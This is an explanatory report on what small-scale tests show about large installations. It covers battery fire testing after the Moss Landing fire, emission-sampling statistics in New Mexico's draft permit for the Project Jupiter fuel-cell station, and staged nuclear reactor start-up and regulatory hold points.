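The first phase of the Moss Landing battery in California could deliver 300 megawatts and store 1,200 megawatt-hours. Its owner, Vistra, had put it in an old turbine hall, with 4,539 racks stacked two high on both floors. Each rack held 22 modules, for a total of nearly 100,000 modules. LG's racks had been through UL 9540A testing. If the unit-level test burned a single rack, the installation had about 4,500 times as many racks as the test.

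The authorities approved the design before the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes model fire codes, published the first edition of NFPA 855, the main American standard for such installations.

On 16 January 2025, the Moss Landing battery plant was undergoing a capacity test, which charges the batteries fully to measure how much they can still store. The fire alarm sounded at 14:48. Two hours later, the fire department ordered the exhaust fans turned on to clear the smoke and turned off the overhead sprinklers, which were not controlling the fire. By 18:30, flames had broken through the roof. The fire damaged about 55 percent of the batteries, according to *Moss Landing Vistra Battery Fire Response*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's page on the clean-up.

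Vistra said in an April update that the cause was still unknown, according to Batteries International's *‘Too costly’ to repair part of California BESS after Moss Landing fire* (2026), and California's regulators had still not determined it in September. A full battery has more energy to release, so the capacity test may have contributed to the fire. WECC cites a study in which 18 of 23 South Korean battery fires occurred above 95 percent charge, but that count means little unless we also know how much time the batteries normally spent nearly full.

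The building had a system designed to inject water into any overheating module. It malfunctioned in September 2021. Vistra found that traces of smoke had armed the system and that failed couplings had sprayed water onto racks. In 2025, the system did not prevent the loss of the building. WECC points out that heat passes easily between metal racks that are close together, while air gaps slow it down. A test of one rack reveals little about a hall where a rack may have burning racks on several sides and on the floor below.

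The danger also lasted much longer than any fire test. The ruins caught fire again in February 2025 and in September 2026, 20 months after the first fire. *Moss Landing's burned battery plant is on fire — again* (Becker and Reyes-Velarde, 2026) reported, from a briefing by the local fire chief, that the September fire began when about 1,200 charged modules that workers could not reach ignited spontaneously. County officials told residents to stay indoors for part of the day.

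### Burning a whole unit on purpose

The 2026 edition of NFPA 855, released in September 2025, requires large-scale fire testing. According to the American Clean Power Association, the main reason for changing the tests was that products with good UL 9540A results had caught fire. Energy-Storage.news' *National Fire Protection Association releases NFPA 855 ESS safety standard, 2026 edition* (2025) describes large-scale testing as setting entire units on fire and letting them burn with all fire suppression disabled. An approved laboratory has to conduct or witness the test, identify the gases released, and show that a fire in one unit will not spread to the next.

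NFPA 855 does not give a detailed procedure. UL supplied one in March 2026 with the sixth edition of UL 9540A, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In outline, the test works like this:

1. The testers place target units around the one they will burn, at the smallest spacing the manufacturer recommends. Instrumented walls can replace some of the targets.
2. They assume that any gas explosion has already happened, so vents it would have opened let in air.
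3. They deliberately ignite the gas coming from the cells. They can also use another source, such as a propane burner, to establish the fire.
4. The fire has to consume most of the fuel in the unit, including cells and plastics.
5. Temperature sensors inside the target units record whether cells there become dangerously hot or go into runaway. Where applicable, the testers also measure heat flux, the rate at which heat reaches each square metre of a surface.

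To pass, the product must stay within set limits on temperature and heat flux, and the fire must not spread. EnergyTech's *Large-Scale Fire Testing Requirements of NFPA 855 and Why It Matters* summarises the aim as no ignition, thermal runaway or unacceptable temperatures in adjacent units. The cell and module tests are still required, but good results on them no longer exempt a manufacturer from further testing. Most manufacturers skip the unit-level test and go straight to the large-scale fire test.

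Some tests run with fire suppression on. Energy-Storage.news' *UL9540A* (2026) describes a typical test with suppression and detection disabled, but for indoor products, the sixth edition also evaluates whether the building's sprinklers can control the fire. Schraiber and Schwalb acknowledge that designers have had few measurements of how much water such sprinklers need. A built-in system that actively stops runaway may also stay on if a separate unit-level test shows that it works. A reviewer therefore has to check which systems were running before comparing two passing results.

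A second procedure comes from CSA Group, a Canadian standards and testing organisation. It was first published in 2024 as *Large-scale fire test (LSFT) procedure*, without the formal committee review that a standard needs. A reviewed version followed in 2025 as part of CSA/ANSI C800. The American Clean Power Association counts two pages in the C800 fire procedure, compared with thirty in UL's.

But C800 requires more kinds of data, including the peak rate of heat release, readings from the battery's management system, when safety systems activated, and whether communications survived. The trade group says UL's mandatory data are mainly temperatures. IndustryWeek's *What the 6th Edition of UL 9540A Means for Battery Storage Safety* presents UL 9540A as the baseline for certification and C800 as extra information for engineers and local officials.

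In 2025, CSA Group proposed an amendment that would have named its procedure in NFPA 855, arguing that the lack of a defined method was causing confusion and inconsistent results (NFPA, *TIA Log No.: 1852*, 2025). CSA and UL both sell these tests, so neither is neutral about which one a project needs. UL's detailed procedure makes results easier for a reviewer to compare, while C800's extra measurements help when the site differs from the test.

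### What one burning unit leaves open

A pass rests on a single trial, so a manufacturer would have an even chance of passing even if fire spread to a neighbouring container in half of all such fires. No manufacturer will burn enough containers to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fire spreads less than 5 percent of the time, which would take 59 passes in a row.

The temperature margin in the target unit is therefore more informative than the pass. According to WECC, nickel manganese cobalt cells can become unstable at about 160 °C, and lithium iron phosphate cells, which many newer installations use, at 230 °C. A lithium iron phosphate target that peaked at 60 °C is much stronger evidence than one that peaked at 200 °C, even if neither went into runaway.

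Some differences between the test and the site require calculation. An engineer has to use the test measurements to estimate what would happen in the strongest wind expected at the site. The Victorian fire shows why this estimate deserves as much scrutiny as the test itself. It would be easier to check if laboratories always measured heat release and flame height as well as temperatures in the targets.

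In some layouts, a unit can sit between two burning ones and receive heat from both sides, which the test with one burning unit does not cover. This could happen even if the first fire would not spread, because a flood or a faulty batch of coolant fittings could start fires in several units. Spacing the units apart does not prevent such common-cause failures. Installations can also differ from the test in how units are stacked. WECC reports that the draft of the 2026 edition allowed stacked enclosures only if a large-scale test showed that fire would not spread beyond the stack.

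Smoke is a problem even if the fire stays in one unit. Some local authorities require a model of where toxic smoke would go, but the sixth edition does not require the gas measurements the model needs. Such a model usually starts from the number of units expected to burn. If it assumes only one will burn because the unit passed its fire test, and the fire spreads to others anyway, the smoke estimate will also be too low.

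Unburned gas can collect and explode, as it did at McMicken. Igniting the gas makes the fire test more severe but also burns it off, so a product can pass the test and still be able to explode. NFPA 855 deals with explosions separately. According to Exponent's *The 2026 edition of NFPA 855 contains numerous updates* (2026), the new edition no longer accepts panels that release the pressure of an explosion as the main protection. The installation needs a system that prevents dangerous gas concentrations, or an alternative supported by installation-level tests and engineering analysis. The design must also account for gas moving between connected units.

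### What the local authority does with the result

The decision usually falls to a fire marshal or building official, whom the codes call the authority having jurisdiction. According to CSA Group's proposal, applicants can use fire tests under NFPA 855 to justify departures from its standard limits, including more stored energy, smaller gaps between units and less clearance around escape routes. Test results that make a site look safer can therefore lead to approval of a denser one, where a mistake would do more harm.

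The reviewer's first job is to compare the test report with the site plan. The questions below follow from the fires and test procedures described above:

- Is the tested product the one the developer will install, with the same cells, enclosure and software?
- Are the gaps on the plan at least as large as those in the test, in every direction, including above?
- Was the battery fully charged, and did most of it burn?
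- Which protective systems were off, and will the others work at this site after a power failure?
- How hot did the target units get, and for how long did the testers keep watching?
- How do the wind, walls, transformers and slopes at the site differ from the test?

The answers go into a hazard mitigation analysis, which examines how the installation could fail and how well its protections would respond. It covers thermal runaway, gas, explosions, detection, ventilation and the separation between units. Earlier editions of NFPA 855 required this analysis only in certain cases, such as when a project exceeded the energy limits. The 2026 edition requires it by default for most installations. For a scale-up, it is the closest thing in battery permitting to a safety case, because it has to show how the test results apply to the site.

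An official cannot always require the newest test. NFPA publishes a new edition every three years, but it has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. Anthrathodiyil notes that many places still enforce codes based on earlier editions. A developer could therefore obtain a permit in 2027 with a test that ended after a few cells burned. According to CSA Group, many authorities have asked for large-scale tests anyway.

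The term "large-scale fire testing" can mislead officials because the first edition of NFPA 855 used it for ordinary UL 9540A tests, and NFPA changed it only in 2023. An older report with that term on its cover may describe a test in which the unit never fully burned. UL's engineers say there is a proposal to print the edition of UL 9540A on each product's label, which would help.

Energy Safe Victoria's decision in September 2021 shows how a regulator can act on incomplete evidence. It was not a new permit. Tesla needed the regulator's agreement to resume commissioning the remaining Megapacks. Tesla had recreated the fault in tests, and Energy Safe Victoria compared the results with the scene, video and data from the fire. It then said that it had no objection to a restart if certain measures were in place. These included:

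- pressure-testing every cooling system on site and inspecting it for leaks
- confirming that monitoring works before power flows
- taking a battery module out of service automatically when its electrical insulation fails
- keeping the controller for the emergency fuse switched on when someone uses the key lock

All four measures make a first fire less likely or easier to catch early, but none stops a fire from reaching the next unit in a strong wind. The regulator allowed work to resume while Tesla was still investigating the spread and developing a fix, so for a time the site's safety depended mainly on preventing a first fire. The decision was easier to defend because the fire had stopped at two of the 212 units.

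### Is the test worth its cost?

Fire engineers have practical objections to the tests. Jensen Hughes, a fire-engineering firm, helps clients choose between the procedures. *Large Scale Fire Testing*, by its engineer Jordan, describes the tests as expensive, hazardous and "not guaranteed to provide the information required" to justify a proposed layout. A manufacturer might burn a container with neighbouring containers three metres away, then find that a customer wants them closer or that the local fire marshal wants smoke data that was not collected.

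The American Clean Power Association accepts that the cost is high but concludes that laboratories should collect the optional data while they have a unit burning. That seems right, because the extra instruments should cost little compared with the destroyed container, and engineers can use the data in their calculations when a site differs from the test. The manufacturer can also spread the cost over every site that uses the product, whereas a reactor developer may have only one plant from which to recover the cost of a prototype.

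The industry argues more broadly that these tests show a complete fire stays in one unit, so it no longer has to argue that cells rarely fail. Some manufacturers told WECC that they rely on such tests and their products' operating record, and install no system to stop thermal runaway. A pass with a wide temperature margin is good evidence for spaced outdoor containers in ordinary wind, but much weaker evidence for a crowded building. A developer proposing another hall like Moss Landing would need a test that includes several racks, the ceiling and the sprinklers.

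Test results also become outdated quickly. WECC found that a system designed in 2020 "bears little resemblance" to those companies install now, even in projects of similar size. Burning another container is expensive, so a manufacturer that changes its cells or moves a vent will want to keep using the old result. The reviewer then has to decide whether the change could affect how the unit burns. If only the cells are different, the reviewer can ask for a new module test first.

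## Multiplying one small unit by thousands: fuel-cell power stations

Like a battery manufacturer, a fuel-cell developer can test a real unit before building the plant, and the test does not have to destroy the unit. Engineers put a probe in the exhaust, measure the pollutants for a few hours and divide the mass of each by the electricity generated to get its emission factor. Multiplying this factor by a year's output gives the annual total that the regulator compares with the legal threshold. For Project Jupiter, the applicant has to show that factors measured over a few hours will hold for thousands of untested units over years of operation.

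### How an emission factor became an annual limit

The New Mexico Environment Department's July draft caps the station's output at 21,567,164 megawatt-hours a year. That is what 2,462 megawatts would generate by running at full power for all 8,760 hours, so the cap does not restrict the operator. The draft also limits nitrogen oxides to 37.2 tons (74,400 pounds) a year, or 0.00345 pounds per megawatt-hour at the capped output.

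The draft's rules on later testing contain a slightly lower reference value, 0.003. The other pollutants follow the same pattern:

| Pollutant | Reference value (lb/MWh) | Value implied by the annual limit (lb/MWh) | Annual limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.00300 | 0.00345 | 37.2 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.01300 | 0.01495 | 161.2 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 0.01000 | 0.01150 | 124.0 |
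| Fine particles | 0.00608 | 0.00699 | 75.4 |

In every row, the limit is the reference value plus 15 percent. This supports Wallack's statement that the applicant's consultants had added a 15 percent safety margin. The New Mexico Environment Department found the same margin in the greenhouse gas estimate and removed it, which cut the figure from 10.1 million tons to 8.8 million. It kept the margin for the pollutants in the table.

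Wallack argues that consultants who were confident in their numbers would not have added a margin. That seems unfair, because any estimate from a few tests needs one. But in a reactor calculation the limit is fixed and the prediction has to stay below it, whereas here the prediction plus the margin became the limit, so a larger margin would have allowed the operator to emit more. The margin still gives the neighbours some protection, because the department modelled the air around the station using the higher figures.

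### What the tests covered

The other part of Wallack's account, three four-hour tests of a 65-kilowatt unit, has less support. The draft permit, the Statement of Basis and the state's modelling review do not give the size of the tested unit or the length of the tests, so the account rests on one public comment unless the contractor's review of emission tests confirms it. It is plausible, since American exhaust tests usually consist of three runs and longer runs help to measure pollutants at low concentrations.

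If the account is right, the three runs show how much one unit's emissions vary from hour to hour, but not how much emissions vary from unit to unit, which matters more for a station with thousands of units.

There is some evidence about the complete product. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) certifies small generators, and according to its *Executive Order DG 058* (2024), Bloom demonstrated that its 325-kilowatt model, which Project Jupiter would mainly use, met California's emission standards. But California's carbon monoxide standard is 0.10 pounds per megawatt-hour, nearly seven times the rate behind New Mexico's limit. A station that only just met that standard would emit 1,078 tons of carbon monoxide a year. The certificate therefore shows that the product is fairly clean, but not that it is as clean as assumed in the application.

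The pollutants are also hard to measure at such low levels. Yucca Growth Infrastructure's *Startup, Shutdown, and Maintenance Emissions (SSM)* (2026), part of the company's revised permit application, reports that Bloom believes its equipment emits no particles. Bloom thinks the tests may read too high and pick up dust from the intake air. The 75.4 tons of particles may therefore be partly or wholly an artefact of the method, in which case the estimate is conservative.

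A similar problem may affect carbon monoxide. At the permitted rate, the exhaust would contain only a few tenths of a part per million, close to the level in outdoor air.

### Sixty times larger, or 38,000?

The ratio of about 37,900 to the tested unit is the right one for judging the emission factor, because the applicant multiplies that unit's result up to the size of the station. For judging whether anyone can run so many fuel cells together, the better comparison is with existing plants:

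| Compared with | Size (megawatts) | Project Jupiter's output divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| The 65-kilowatt unit that Wallack describes | 0.065 | 37,900 |
| Red Lion, Delaware, operating | 24.9 | 99 |
| A Bloom plant in South Korea | 40 | 62 |
| Yellow Box, Texas, approved but not built | 560 | 4.4 |
| All the fuel cells Bloom had deployed by early 2026 | 1,500 | 1.6 |

None of these supports Wallack's ratio of 1,000. Bloom Energy (2026) reports deploying more than 1.5 gigawatts at over 1,200 sites, an average of just over a megawatt per site. Project Jupiter, in the last row, would put more capacity than that entire fleet on one site.

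The Delaware and Texas figures come from a table in the department's Statement of Basis, where the department calls the technology "proven and commercially operational". In the same passage, the department notes that only one of the other projects exceeds half a gigawatt. That project, Yellow Box, has not been built. All the operating plants in the table use an older Bloom model, the ES5, whereas Project Jupiter would use the ES 6.5. The department reserved the right to re-evaluate the technology's capabilities.

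### How large an error would matter

The station's carbon monoxide emissions would reach the 250-ton threshold for the stricter federal review if its emission factor averaged 0.0232 pounds per megawatt-hour, 78 percent above the reference value. To trigger the same review, emissions of volatile organic compounds would have to double from their permitted rate, those of fine particles would have to more than triple, and those of nitrogen oxides would have to rise nearly sevenfold.

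A 78 percent error is large for a well-measured quantity, but not for a trace gas measured on one unit. Crossing the threshold would trigger the stricter review, which requires the best available pollution controls. The draft permit specifies none. Wallack suggests catalysts, which could remove more than 90 percent of the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides.

The output cap that the developers offered in October would leave a larger margin for error. A 35 percent cut would lower permitted carbon monoxide to about 105 tons, so the emission factor would have to be 2.4 times the permitted rate for emissions to reach 250 tons. However, if the operator meets the cap by running every unit at part power, someone needs to check that a factor measured at one power level holds at another.

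The margin for error is smaller for local air quality than for the annual totals. In its *10883 Yucca Growth Infrastructure-YGI Microgrid Modeling Review Report* (2026), the department predicted how the exhaust from all 2,275 stacks would spread. The highest predicted one-hour concentration of nitrogen dioxide was 5.68 micrograms per cubic metre. Above 7.52, the department would have had to add the pollution from other sources and compare the total with the legal standard. A prediction about 32 percent higher would have reached that threshold.

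The predicted annual average for fine particles is 8.2 micrograms per cubic metre, of which 7.3 is already in the air. The department compared the total with a standard of 12, which the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered to 9 in 2024, though it later asked a court to cancel the change. Doubling the station's contribution would bring the total to 8.95, just under the lower standard. The doubling that department staff noted in October could therefore matter a good deal, depending on which estimates it affected.

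A reviewer can also check such a model with simple physics. The department modelled each stack as 8.2 feet wide, with exhaust leaving at 16.4 feet per second and 350°F. The exhaust from 2,275 such stacks would carry away roughly 6,000 megawatts of heat. But the station's permitted gas supply would provide only about 4,700 megawatts, and more than half of that would become electricity, so at least one of the stack figures seems wrong. Overstating the heat makes the modelled exhaust rise too high, which lowers the predicted ground-level concentrations.

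The ozone estimates also disagree. The modelling review puts the station's contribution at 1.546 micrograms per cubic metre, while the Statement of Basis puts it at 0.18. Both are below the significance level of 1.96, but the higher estimate would reach that level if the true contribution were only 27 percent greater.

### What a clean sample proves

Besides the emission factor in the application, the department relies on tests of running clusters (groups of units that share a stack). Each quarter, the operator must test 1 percent of the clusters that have recently reached full production. If fewer than 600 have done so, it must test at least six, or all of them if there are fewer than six. One percent of all 2,275 clusters is about 23.

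Suppose a fraction p of all clusters emits more than some chosen value. The chance that a cluster picked at random passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean sample would be a surprise, so one can reject any p that large. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest fraction that a clean sample leaves open:

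p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the 23 tests exceeds the value, up to 12 percent of the clusters could still exceed it, at 95 percent confidence. This is the zero-failure bound, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/23) = 0.122.

| Clusters tested, all passing | Share that could still exceed the value | Clusters, out of 2,275 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2,161 |
| 2 | 78% | 1,766 |
| 6 | 39% | 894 |
| 23 | 12% | 278 |
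| 59 | 5% | 113 |
| 299 | 1% | 23 |

The first row applies to the application itself if its evidence comes from a single unit. One unit without faults provides almost no statistical evidence about the others, so any confidence in them has to come from knowledge of the design and of how consistently the factory builds it.

The number of clusters tested matters much more than the percentage. If six clusters are tested and none fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent, whether the six came from 600 clusters or 6,000. Testing 1 percent of the clusters therefore gives stronger evidence when there are more of them, because it means more tests. The same formula applies to hours of trouble-free running and to an AI model's harmless answers to a series of queries.

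The limits apply to the whole station, so one cluster over the chosen value does not by itself put the station over its limit. The result also depends on how far over the value the bad clusters are. Suppose 12 percent of clusters are bad and the rest emit carbon monoxide exactly at the reference value. The bad ones would have to emit 2.2 times that value to break the annual limit, and 7.4 times to reach 250 tons. If 39 percent are bad, those figures fall to 1.4 and 3 times. So 23 clean tests would be fairly good evidence that the station is below the 250-ton threshold, but six would not.

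The pace of construction also affects the evidence. If the developers started all the clusters in one quarter, the operator would test 23. If they spread the work evenly over eight quarters, about 284 clusters would start each quarter, and the operator would test six of them. If all 48 tests were clean, the bound for the whole station would fall to 6 percent. But in the first quarter the department would have only six results while construction continued.

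### Choosing which clusters to test

The formula assumes random sampling, in which every cluster has the same chance of selection. The draft calls for a "representative number" of clusters in the first tests but does not specify how to choose them. An operator could pick clusters it had just serviced or those easiest to reach. The department could prevent this by choosing the clusters itself, at random, shortly before each test.

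For the later yearly tests, the operator must choose the least efficient clusters that haven't yet been tested. This is a sensible way to look for problems. If poor efficiency and high emissions always went together, a clean result from the 23 least efficient clusters would clear the whole station, which a random sample could not do.

Carbon monoxide emissions may be only weakly connected to efficiency. At ten times the reference value, or 0.13 pounds per megawatt-hour, the carbon monoxide would contain less than 0.02 percent as much energy as the electricity generated, so a cluster could emit that much without any visible loss of efficiency. If so, the rule of testing the least efficient clusters would find worn cells but could miss a fault in how a unit burns off its leftover fuel. The department could ask for half of the yearly tests to be on randomly chosen clusters and keep the other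 half for the least efficient ones.

### Fuel cells that age together

A twelve-hour test cannot show how a power module's emissions change over its five years of use. The yearly tests address this in part. Each year, the operator retests 1 percent of the clusters, and it may not return to any cluster until it has retested them all. Only about 5 percent of clusters would therefore be retested during the life of a set of modules.

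The operator may also reduce testing early. If every result from the first tests and the first year of yearly tests is below 75 percent of the reference values, or too low for the method to detect, the number falls to two clusters a year for each year's batch. By then, up to 46 clusters would have passed if all had started in the same year, which limits the bad fraction to about 6 percent. That makes the reduction reasonable for young modules, but the tests would have covered only modules one or two years old. Since the clusters would all start within a few years of each other, most would reach old age at about the same time, when the operator might be testing only two to four a year. It would be safer to allow the reduction only after a batch has passed tests near the end of its modules' life.

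The detection rule is also a weakness. If a test method could not detect carbon monoxide below twice the reference value, a station built from clusters reported as "nothing detected" could still emit up to 280 tons. The department should therefore ask for each test's detection limit and compare it with the reference value.

Ageing cells normally need more gas to produce the same electricity. The draft caps the gas supply at 136,782 million cubic feet a year, or about 6,340 cubic feet per megawatt-hour at full output. If ageing raised gas use per megawatt-hour 5 percent above that level, the operator would have to cut output by about 5 percent. The cap therefore limits carbon dioxide emissions, but it provides no information about trace pollutants.

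How quickly Bloom's cells lose performance is in dispute. Hunterbrook, a news organisation that has criticised Bloom's performance data, has an affiliated investment fund, so it may have a financial interest in how investors react. Bloom has an interest in defending its cells, and under the draft it would both supply and operate the station. The department would not have to rely on either party's claims, because the draft requires an electricity meter on every energy server and continuous measurement of the gas supply. Within a few years, the department could see from those records how the station's efficiency changes with age.

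### One fault in many clusters

Random sampling works best when clusters develop faults independently. Suppose each of the 2,275 clusters has a 1 percent chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are unrelated, about 23 clusters will develop one each year, and hardly ever more than 40. If the faults all share one cause, no cluster will develop one in 99 years out of 100, and every cluster will in the other year. The long-run average is the same, but in a typical year even testing every cluster would find nothing.

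Project Jupiter's clusters could fail together for several reasons. They would receive the same gas, run in the same heat and dust, and probably use the same software. Many would also contain modules made in the same weeks. Each of the 95 central units that remove sulphur would serve about 24 clusters, or some 26 megawatts. If the operator tested 23 clusters served by the same unit, it would have tested the station's sulphur removal only once. The sample should therefore cover different sulphur units and production batches.

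Each sulphur unit has two vessels in series, so the second can catch what the first lets through. The draft requires the operator to sample the gas leaving at least 5 percent of the 95 sulphur units each year, which means five units. If all five are clean, a version of the bound adjusted for the small total still allows up to 41 of the 95 to be faulty. The operator would renew the sulphur-absorbing material about every two years, but sampling five units a year would take 19 years to cover them all. Sampling all 95 every year would be a cheap improvement, since a clogged or exhausted unit affects 24 clusters.

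Every fuel-cell unit would also have temperature and pressure sensors and would shut down automatically if a reading went out of range. This protects against many faults in single units, but a shared fault could shut down hundreds of units together. The draft does not allow backup generators, and the fuel cells must also supply the data centre's backup power, so a shared fault could cut off the main and backup supplies at once. That is not an air-quality problem in itself, but it could lead the developers to ask for turbines or diesel engines later. The department has warned that adding them could bring the whole station under the stricter review, as if construction had not begun.

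### After a bad result

Once the operator has reduced its testing, it has to return to 1 percent a year only if a result exceeds ten times the reference value, or 0.13 pounds per megawatt-hour for carbon monoxide. If every cluster emitted just under that amount, the station would release about 1,400 tons of carbon monoxide a year, more than five times the 250-ton threshold. Each of the other three pollutants would also exceed 250 tons if every cluster emitted just under ten times its reference value.

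A different, much stricter rule in the draft requires the operator to calculate the station's emissions every month by multiplying its total output by the highest result from the most recent tests. If one cluster tested at five times the reference value for carbon monoxide, the operator would not have to test any more clusters. But at full output, the calculated total would be about 700 tons a year, far above the permitted 161.2, even if every other cluster was clean.

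Using the highest result is a cautious way to deal with a small sample, but it discourages extra testing, because testing another cluster can raise the calculated total but cannot lower it. An operator that has tested two clusters will usually have a lower maximum than one that has tested 23. Since the calculation uses the most recent tests, a repair followed by a clean retest might also remove a bad result from the total, even though untested clusters may have the same fault.

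Linking the two rules would be better. If a cluster tests above the permitted rate, the regulator could require the operator to test more clusters, starting with those that share a production batch or sulphur unit with it. The operator could then use an average with an allowance for uncertainty, so further results within the limit would count in its favour.

### Small tolerances on a large site

Some other rules in the draft show how an amount that would hardly matter at one unit becomes important at thousands. At least 98 percent of the gas entering the site must reach the fuel cells, as measured by meters accurate to about 2 percent. The remaining 2 percent could be as much as 2.7 billion cubic feet a year.

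Yucca Growth Infrastructure assumed in its venting calculations that natural gas weighs 0.043 pounds per cubic foot and that volatile organic compounds make up 2 percent of its weight. On those figures, a 2 percent leak would release about 1,180 tons of these compounds a year. A leak of only 0.21 percent would raise the station's total from 124 to 250 tons, and the meters could not reliably detect it. Leaks from pipe joints may not count towards the legal threshold for this type of plant, but the compounds would still enter the air. Regular leak surveys would find these leaks better than subtracting one large meter reading from another.

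The draft also appears to use a figure for the whole site as the figure for one unit. Starting up the sulphur units vents some gas, and Yucca calculates a total of 780,900 cubic feet for all 95 of them (95 units × 2 vessels × 3 purges × 1,370 cubic feet). One of the department's two alternative conditions gives that total as the amount from a single unit. Under that formula, the calculated emissions would exceed the annual limit of 0.34 tons on the second start-up, although the real emissions would be about a hundredth of the calculated amount. The other condition avoids the mistake by limiting purges to 570 a year.

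Yucca had argued that this venting was too small to need a limit, but the department could not verify how many purges the equipment would need, so it made the applicant's assumption a condition of the permit. A regulator can do the same with other assumptions in a scale-up if someone can measure whether the operator keeps to them.

### Hilliard: a smaller step with a layout problem

The utility AEP Ohio plans to power a data centre in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, with 228 fuel-cell units. Their combined capacity would be 73 megawatts, about one thirty-fourth of Project Jupiter's. Staff at the Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves large energy projects, called fuel cells well established. That description is reasonable for a plant of this size, because it would be less than twice as large as the South Korean plant and about three times as large as Red Lion.

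But experience with the technology does not show how exhaust will behave at a particular site. *Air Modeling Review of Proposed Data Center Fuel Cells* (2026), a technical memorandum for the City of Hilliard, focuses on the layout. The exhaust openings seem to be level with the tops of the units or below them, and the rows are close together. Wind passing over the units creates turbulent wakes, which can pull the exhaust down and circulate it between the rows, an effect called downwash. Testing a single unit alone would not reveal this effect, even if the emission factor were accurate.

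Project Jupiter's developers have partly dealt with this. Its stacks must be at least 30 feet high, about 5 feet above the structures that house the fuel cells, and the department included downwash from 425 of those structures in its model. Project Jupiter is the far larger station, and its treatment of this problem is better documented, although the questions about the heat in its exhaust affect the same model.

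The city has appealed the Hilliard project's approval. New Mexico's table of other fuel-cell projects lists an AEP Ohio project that has its permits and began construction in 2026. This may well be the Hilliard plant, although the table gives a capacity of only 7 megawatts. If so, construction began during the dispute, and moving the exhaust openings will become more expensive the longer the dispute lasts.

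### The arguments over Project Jupiter

The strongest argument for the station is that it would repeat a factory-made unit that already runs at many sites. Engineers can measure each cluster's exhaust after installation, and the operator can shut down a cluster that emits too much, or replace its modules, without stopping the others. A mistake in the emission factor would therefore be easier to correct than one in the core of a large reactor. According to the application's own figures, the station would also emit very little of most pollutants for its size.

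The station's opponents object to the amount of greenhouse gas, the lack of pollution controls and the thin evidence behind the emission factors. The greenhouse gas objection does not depend on small-scale tests, because the carbon dioxide emissions can be calculated from the amount of gas the station uses. The objection to the evidence is sound, but it is a better reason to test more units and older modules than to refuse the permit. The developers could answer much of it by building the first few hundred clusters and testing 59 of them at random before adding more.

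The department had received about 22,500 comments by early July, though some people reported that others had submitted comments in their names without permission. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, moved to dismiss the application. In August, the hearing officer found that the motion was not ready for a decision because the group had not yet established the facts it relied on, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Sua Sponte Order* (2026).

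Witnesses would give sworn technical evidence about the tests at the public hearing. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Amended Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) required them to submit their full testimony and its technical basis in advance. The department first announced the hearing for 17 August and then for 14 September, while its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives 19 October. By early November, the state and the developers were asking for a further delay. In late October, the permit on the department's public list of documents was still the July draft, so the department can still change the testing rules before anyone installs a fuel cell under them.

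## Approving in steps, with limits and reasons to stop

If Project Jupiter's developers built a few hundred fuel-cell clusters and tested a sample before adding more, New Mexico could make several small decisions instead of one large one. Each decision after the first would rest on results from the plant itself. Reactor operators and drug companies already proceed in stages, and some of their stages have protected people much better than others.

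### Bringing a reactor up to power

A new reactor takes months to get from an empty core to full power. NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a guide to what the agency's staff will accept, describes the usual steps. Schedules for past plants have typically allowed at least nine months for tests before fuel loading and three months for start-up.

The crew loads the fuel in small increments while detectors count neutrons. On average, each fission leads to k further fissions, and the chain reaction sustains itself once k reaches 1. Below that point, the neutron count is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so raising k from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the count. The crew plots the inverse of the count, which falls towards zero as k approaches 1. After each increment, they can extend the line to estimate how much more fuel the core can safely take. They stop if the count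 departs from the prediction, if they lose contact with the control room, or if a detector or the emergency boron system fails.

The operators then start the chain reaction, slowly enough that the power grows less than tenfold in a minute. They run the first tests below about 5 percent of full power, measuring how strongly the control rods hold back the reaction and how it responds to temperature. After that they raise the power to about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. At each level they follow much the same routine:

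1. They run the tests for that level and compare the measurements with predictions.
2. They use the results to estimate how close the hottest fuel would come to its limits at the next level, including any overshoot before the reactor shuts down.
3. They reset the automatic shutdown to no more than 20 percent above the next level. For a step to 75 percent, that means about 90 percent of full power.
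4. They get approval to continue from people whom the plant's owner has designated.

The predictions use realistic values rather than the pessimistic ones in the accident analysis. This makes the comparison a real test, since a reactor could easily do better than a pessimistic prediction even if the model behind it was wrong. Each step also raises the power by a smaller proportion than the one before. Going from 5 to 25 percent of full power multiplies it by five, while the last step adds only a third. Faults are easier to fix early, when little radioactive material has built up.

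NRC inspectors watch some of the tests and check selected results, but under the guide the owner's staff approve the move to each power level. TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer would need its own version of the programme, and the NRC could keep some of those approvals for itself when it issues the operating licence.

### Who can release a hold point

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes more of these decisions itself. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) lists typical hold points: the first structural concrete, the arrival of nuclear fuel on the site and the first self-sustaining reaction. For each, the company submits a safety case for the next activity, and ONR decides whether the case is adequate.

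ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes two ways ONR can set a hold point. Its primary powers come from the site licence, and a company that goes ahead without the required consent commits an offence. Its derived powers come from the company's own procedures and have no statutory basis, but ONR can use its primary powers if the company ignores a hold point set this way. ONR can release such a hold point with a letter or an email.

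ONR required formal consent to install the first reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C, in Somerset. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) explains that lifting the vessel, which weighs almost 500 tonnes, posed little direct nuclear risk. ONR required consent mainly because of earlier doubts about the vessel's quality, including irregularities in Japan Steel Works' records for some nuclear forgings. The safety case has to show that the vessel will not burst, because it cannot show that the consequences of a burst would be tolerable.

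A panel at the company reviewed the evidence first. The company's internal regulator agreed to the release, as did its nuclear safety committee in September 2024. ONR gave its consent only after these steps. Of the 20 points unresolved when the vessel left the factory, six were still open, but ONR accepted that the remaining work would only add confirmation and would finish before the plant's hot tests. ONR had also agreed to defer 15 of 64 findings originally due by installation, because the related work was scheduled for later. A hold point can therefore be released while some questions are still open, but the record should show why each one can wait and until when.

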